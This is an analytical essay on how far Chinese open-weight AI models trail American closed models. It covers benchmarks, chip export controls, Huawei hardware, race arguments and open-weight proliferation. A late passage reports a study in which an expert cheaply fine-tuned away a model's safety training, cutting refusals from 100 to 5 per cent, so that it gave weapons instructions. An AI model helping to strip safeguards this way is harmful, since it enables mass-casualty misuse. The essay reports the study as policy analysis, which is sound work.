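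Moonshot reported that its K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Opus 5.5. But on Agent Arena, which estimates from real working sessions how often a model satisfies its users, it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall after more than 17,500 sessions, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese site IT Home.

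Hacking tests will be a poor measure of K3.1 Pro's general capability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

### Benchmark tuning or weaker generalisation?

Clark suspected soon after the launch that Moonshot had tuned K3 to known tests. A model tuned this way should do well on those tests but worse on unpublished tests of the same skill. A model that generalises poorly should struggle with long or unfamiliar tasks, even public ones.

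CAISI's results allow a fairly direct check for tuning, because two of its benchmarks cover software engineering and only one of them is public. In the public one, SWE-Bench Verified, a model must fix real bugs in well-known open-source projects. In PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on the public test (74 against 79) and by 16 on the unpublished one (44 against 60).

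Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of at most two months. But the model scored 42 per cent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI is part of a government that restricts Chinese labs' access to chips, so its choice of tests could be biased. But it committed to the tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results. It also ran both models on its own servers and reproduced their developers' scores on the GPQA science questions, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. The 17-benchmark comparison supports the same conclusion. If the public and private tests were otherwise alike, familiarity with the public questions would be hiding about four months of the lag.

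All three reasoning benchmarks in that comparison are private, but American labs may have seen some of the questions in advance. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which could make the gap there look larger than it is.

Tuning also doesn't explain the weak results on public tests. ExploitBench and CAISI's collection of hacking challenges are both public. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on its collection at 32 per cent, against 46 for Opus 4.6. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had the same uneven profile. CAISI reported in December 2025 that it beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition, 93.1 to 91.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, however, it scored 56.2 per cent, below the 66.7 of Claude Opus 4, a model more than five months older. The common weakness seems to be long tasks in which a model has to act, check the result and try again.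 Distillation may contribute, since it transfers some skills much better than others.

*Singularity-Bench* (November 2026) tests AI agents on parts of AI development, including training a model and fixing bugs. Closed models averaged 1.01 on its overall index, while open-weight models, all Chinese, averaged 0.53. But Kimi K3 beat the human baseline on one task, the initial training of a language model.

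The result depends heavily on the software a model acts through. GLM-5.3 scored 0.66 with Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.37 with OpenAI's Codex. Using the better score for each of the four Chinese models raises their average to 0.65. Age explains some of the remaining gap, because K3 is older than Opus 5.5, one of the closed models in the test.

K3.1 Pro did poorly on sudo L7, a set of 60 coding tasks that test judgment, such as choosing a design or spotting a hidden risk. In the results published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, it scored 16.7 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32.2 per cent for Fable 5.1, which K3.1 Pro had matched on Raschka's index. Gemini 4 Argon, a closed American model, scored 16.1 per cent, so low scores on this test are not limited to Chinese or open-weight models.

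Some results suggest a smaller gap. Willison (2026) noted at the launch of Moonshot's K3 that it came second only to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's test of long office-type tasks, which is private and so would have been hard to tune a model to. In medical research, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found open-weight models competitive at drawing conclusions from published studies. V4 Pro scored 0.326 for accuracy and OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.337, a difference too small for the test to detect. But o3-deep-research is based on a model from 2025, so matching it is a modest achievement, and the Chinese models may have seen some of the test material in training.

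Both explanations are probably true. Tuning, or at least familiarity with the questions, makes Chinese models look closer on famous tests than they are. Many of them are also weaker on long, unfamiliar work than their general scores suggest, though K3's second place shows that this isn't true for every kind of long task.

### What a lag in months leaves out

Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. In July 2024 the leading open-weight model was American, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka puts 71 days behind closed models. Chinese models were further behind, so that figure understates China's lag at the time.

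By December 2026 the error had reversed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out, and K3.1 Pro led it by about three months. Comparing open-weight models now measures China's position fairly well, as long as Chinese labs release the weights of their best models. They apparently did in spring 2026, since Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch's index, below the open-weight Kimi K2.6. If Alibaba and others keep more of their best models closed, the comparison will make China look further behind than it is.

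All the figures are also based on public releases. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If an American lab finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab releases its own immediately, a public lag of three months means a real lag of six. But Chinese labs have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't measure either side's delay.

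A constant lag means a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up. The American evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months, a follower m months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(m/d). In March 2025 METR reported a doubling time of about seven months, so a three-month lag meant a factor of 2^(3/7), or about 1.35. By November 2026 it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the same lag meant a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. When the leader can manage a 12-hour task, the follower would manage about 8.9 hours at the older pace and 6.7 at the newer one. In March 2025, a lab would have had to be nearly six months behind for the gap to be that large.

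Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data in September and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR later reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is faster than Mozilla's figure for open models. If closed models sustain that pace, the gap in task length will widen instead.

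## What a short gap implies for export controls and an AI race

After four years of American chip controls, Chinese labs are only a few months behind. Either the controls have failed or, as Clark's thesis suggests, they are the main reason the labs are behind at all.

### Four years of chip controls

The first controls, in October 2022, limited a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Officials expected Chinese buyers to be left with the 2017 V100, and thought Nvidia would need years to design anything better for them. But Nvidia's chips contain fuses that the company can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off defective parts. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 to slow the links, left the processing power alone and sold the result legally as the A800. The H800,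 on which DeepSeek trained V3, needed only minor redesign. Officials knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working, but they didn't ban the two chips until October 2023. Until then, there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling, because the legal chips were good enough.

The rules that followed also tended to come late. In July 2024 the press reported a plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run models quickly. The restriction came in December, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that the delay let China stockpile enough memory to keep its own chip production going for a while. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

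In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped refusing by default to license sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Transformer reported that the official in charge told Congress a "trivial" number had shipped by July.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on rented chips in South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters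 or a parent company in China.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing power, so that cluster would have been almost three times the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

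Congress has moved more slowly. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to regulate remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. In July, three other bills on chip exports were reportedly going into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to verify their location. On 3 December, Congress was still considering stricter controls in the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

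### Did the controls fail?

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Engineers with unlimited chips have little reason to use them efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find cheaper ways to train. On this argument, once China can make leading chips itself, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods. The article noted that this argument depends on DeepSeek's reported costs being accurate.

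Some direct evidence supports this. DeepSeek needed its workarounds for the H800's slow links only because of the controls. That shows the controls influenced what its engineers worked on, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek did better than it would have with unrestricted chips.

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. He reasoned that if DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, its supply was within a factor of two or three of the large American labs', so scarcity didn't explain its success. He also argued that companies spend any savings from greater efficiency on training better models, so demand for chips keeps rising. He expected AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought a country could hide a billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips but could hardly hide a hundred billion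 dollars' worth.

RAND added that a chip shortage also limits how many experiments a lab can run, and so how many efficient methods it discovers. If scarcity were good for innovation, poorly funded start-ups would lead the field. The controls had also barely begun to work. DeepSeek's parent company had bought 10,000 A100s before the restrictions. If the H800 had been banned from the start, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance.

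This is a good explanation of why V3 doesn't show that controls can't work. It also makes the case for controls hard to refute, since any Chinese success can be attributed to a loophole. CSIS is more cautious than Amodei. It thinks controls can at best slow China, and only if the US prevents large-scale smuggling and Huawei fails to produce a viable alternative to Nvidia's chips.

By May 2026 Anthropic had turned the argument into a forecast. In its paper, the company says Chinese labs have world-class talent and stay close through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. If the US and its allies cut off all three, Anthropic thinks they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects the lead to reinforce itself, because more compute allows more experiments and AI models increasingly do the research.

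Clark's premise that Chinese researchers are as good as American ones fits this case well. If they were much worse, their labs would trail with or without controls, but if they are equally good, more chips would probably bring their labs level. So Clark's praise for Chinese labs doesn't conflict with his company's lobbying. But the Chinese engineers trying to replace Nvidia could be equally good too, in which case the benefit of the controls would be temporary.

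Two findings would count against the view that a lack of compute holds Chinese labs back. One would be a Chinese lab that had as many good chips as its American rivals for a year or two and still trailed them. The other would be a Chinese lab that kept up on private tests after losing access to American chips and models. Nobody has yet seen a clean case of either. Kimi K3 isn't one, because Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot trained it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. The November rule could provide a better test. If the US enforces it well and the gap is still about four months at the end of 2027, Anthropic's forecast will look doubtful.

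### What Chinese labs say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said the embargo on high-end chips is the company's main constraint. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports his remarks to investors, which leaked in July 2026. He said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, and Huawei could supply 16,000, or 8 per cent. His full order would have taken more than a quarter of the 750,000 that Huawei expected to make that year. Liang called the shortage "basically unsolvable" for now and expected it to last at least three years.

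As a founder talking to investors, Liang had a reason to blame a supplier for his company's position. But he gained nothing politically by contradicting Beijing's line that the controls are futile, and he presumably didn't expect his remarks to become public.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all remote access to Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That alone would add about three months to its average lag, because its newest model would on average be six months old instead of three. Moonshot also lacks chips to serve its customers. Transformer reported that it stopped taking new subscriptions soon after launching K3 because demand was straining its capacity.

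### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to testimony to the House committee on China by Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution. Nvidia alone had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. Developers can also train models on Chinese chips. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 409* that Huawei had trained a model on more than 8,000 of its Ascend chips.

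China has difficulty making enough AI chips. Its factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, so they use older machines in a process that ruins many chips and raises the cost of the rest. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's total output will have 4 per cent of the processing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

Software could get more work out of each chip. In *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) described HiFloat4, a Huawei format for training with 4-bit numbers. Like DeepSeek's 8-bit training, it rescales numbers in blocks. Each block of 64 numbers shares 32 bits of scaling information, so the average is 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4, an open industry format. Clark reported that models trained with HiFloat4 had a final loss about 1 per cent above that of ordinary 16-bit training, compared with 1.5 per cent for MXFP4.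 He suggested that the export controls were perhaps driving such work.

A later version of the paper, *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026), makes the result look more modest. It adds a comparison with Nvidia's own format, NVFP4, which also averages 4.5 bits. HiFloat4 was easier to use. Without corrective techniques, its loss was 1.55 per cent above the baseline, while NVFP4 failed to train until the researchers added an extra scaling step, after which its loss was 2 per cent above the baseline. With further corrections, NVFP4 trailed by only 0.08 to 0.14 percentage points, a margin the researchers don't rely on.

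None of Huawei's Ascend chips can calculate in HiFloat4 yet. The researchers simulated the format using 16-bit arithmetic and measured no improvement in speed or energy use. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support a 4-bit format, NVFP4, so Huawei is a follower here too, and export controls can't be the only reason chipmakers want 4-bit training.

The other attempt uses AI to speed up Huawei's software. *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents working kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic operations on a chip, and asked for faster versions. A new version counted only if it gave correct results on an Ascend 910C. About 70 per cent of the combinations of model and coding tool averaged a speed-up of less than 1.2 times over 17 tasks. Claude Opus 5 did best and more than doubled the speed of seven kernels. GPT-5.6 averaged a speed-up of 1.69 times with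 OpenAI's Codex but only 1.05 times with Anthropic's Claude Code. The best Chinese model, GLM-5.3, produced no correct kernel for seven of the 17 tasks with Codex.

Clark, in *Import AI 482*, called such software an essential ingredient for Chinese AI systems that improve themselves, and a way to narrow the gap with Western chips. So far the gains are small compared with the shortage, which for Liang was a factor of 12.5. A faster kernel also speeds up only its own share of the work. One kernel in the benchmark takes up 8.8 per cent of its original task's computing time, so doubling its speed would save 4.4 per cent. The two best optimisers of Huawei's chips were American models, so restricting access to those models would slow this work too.

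### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

People often argue that the US can't slow down because it has a close rival. If Moonshot is three months behind and every American lab pauses for six, Moonshot could be ahead by the end. The argument is weaker for a single company, since its American competitors are just as close. When K3.1 Pro came out in October, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within five points of one another on Artificial Analysis's index. A lab that paused alone would lose its place to the other American labs first. The Chinese labs matter mainly for a pause that the US government imposes on all American labs.

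Anthropic accepts that a close race is bad for safety, because companies rush their testing and governments hesitate to regulate. It concludes that the US should widen its lead. But a lead allows more caution only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, and the paper doesn't say when a lab would use that lead to slow down.

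Whether a lead of a few months is worth racing for depends on what the leader can do in that time. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed such bugs. A short lead would matter even more if AI research became largely automated, because the leader could then pull away. Amodei treated this only as a possibility, and measurements of the gap don't yet show it happening. A few months make little difference for most economic uses, which take years to spread.

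A third argument starts from Gwern's picture of China, in which labs mostly wait for Western results and copy them. If that is right, American restraint would slow both countries, because Chinese labs would have less to copy. R1 supports this to some extent, since it followed OpenAI's o1. Distillation supports it more strongly, because it requires an existing model to learn from.

Clark's thesis weakens this argument. If Chinese labs trail mainly for lack of chips, they would keep improving during an American pause, though more slowly. DeepSeek has invented methods of its own, and Chan doesn't think distillation can fully explain the Chinese labs' progress. The Chinese labs would probably reach the level at which the Americans had stopped and then have to advance without a leader to follow. No Chinese lab has had to do that yet, so how fast they would improve from there is unknown.

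All three arguments depend on China trying to build general AI first. Chan told Congress that this isn't the government's aim. The government plans to use AI as a tool for manufacturing, health care, research and public services, with particular emphasis on robots. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned $650 billion for 2026 alone. That gap is consistent with Chan's account, but it is poor evidence of intent because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy and, according to Chan, capital is scarce. Chan also says that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about general AI, and he compares the state's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project.

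Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to lead in AI, citing tens of billions of dollars in state investment and the army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is evidence of interest in military AI, which Chan doesn't dispute, but not of a race to general AI. If Chan is right, the US has more room to slow down than the race arguments imply. It would still have to watch for a change in Chinese policy, since a lab like DeepSeek could get close to general AI without the government having planned it.

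### Open weights and the control of a few providers

Clark's own main inference from the short gap is about proliferation. Many proposals for governing AI rely on a small number of companies that can refuse dangerous requests, monitor users, close accounts and withdraw a model if something goes wrong. None of this works once a capable model is available for download. Developers can also pass its abilities to other models cheaply, as DeepSeek did by training small Qwen models on R1's answers. Chip controls may delay further releases, but they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

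The safeguards built into Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 add little protection, according to an independent study that Clark covered in April 2026. An expert used less than $500 of compute and about ten hours' work to cut the model's refusals on a standard set of harmful requests from 100 per cent to 5 per cent. The altered model gave detailed instructions for building bombs and making chemical weapons, and kept nearly all of its abilities. Clark has also suggested that more groups could build strong models by spreading training over many separate computers, as the start-up Prime Intellect did with its 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2.

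The most hopeful reply is that China will stop releasing its best models. Transformer argued in July 2026 that open release makes sense for a country that is behind, as long as the models aren't very dangerous. Beijing has as much to fear from a freely available hacking tool as Washington does, so it would probably restrict releases once Chinese models became that capable at hacking, which Transformer expected within about six months. Reuters had already reported that the government was considering such limits. Moonshot still released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, but it first reduced the model's ability to write exploits, which partly fits the prediction. This should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, though a determined user may be able to train some of the ability back.

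Another reply is that few people can run the largest models. At 4 bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s. That rules out most individuals, but not a company, a government or a criminal group that can rent a few servers.

Some people don't want the few providers to have such control. Nearly 200 start-ups and AI companies urged the Trump administration in July not to ban Chinese open-weight models, Transformer reported, because a ban would favour Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that relying on a single model would make the world more vulnerable, since everyone would share one point of failure. Both Nvidia and Anthropic have a commercial interest in this debate, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells a closed alternative.

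The lag offers a more limited defence. If open-weight models reach a dangerous ability four to seven months after closed ones, as the British AI Security Institute estimated for hacking, defenders who get early access to the closed models have that long to prepare. Firefox's developers used Mythos this way. Four months may be enough to repair a browser, but hospitals and power companies often take much longer to update their systems, and faster software repairs don't prevent misuse in biology or chemistry.
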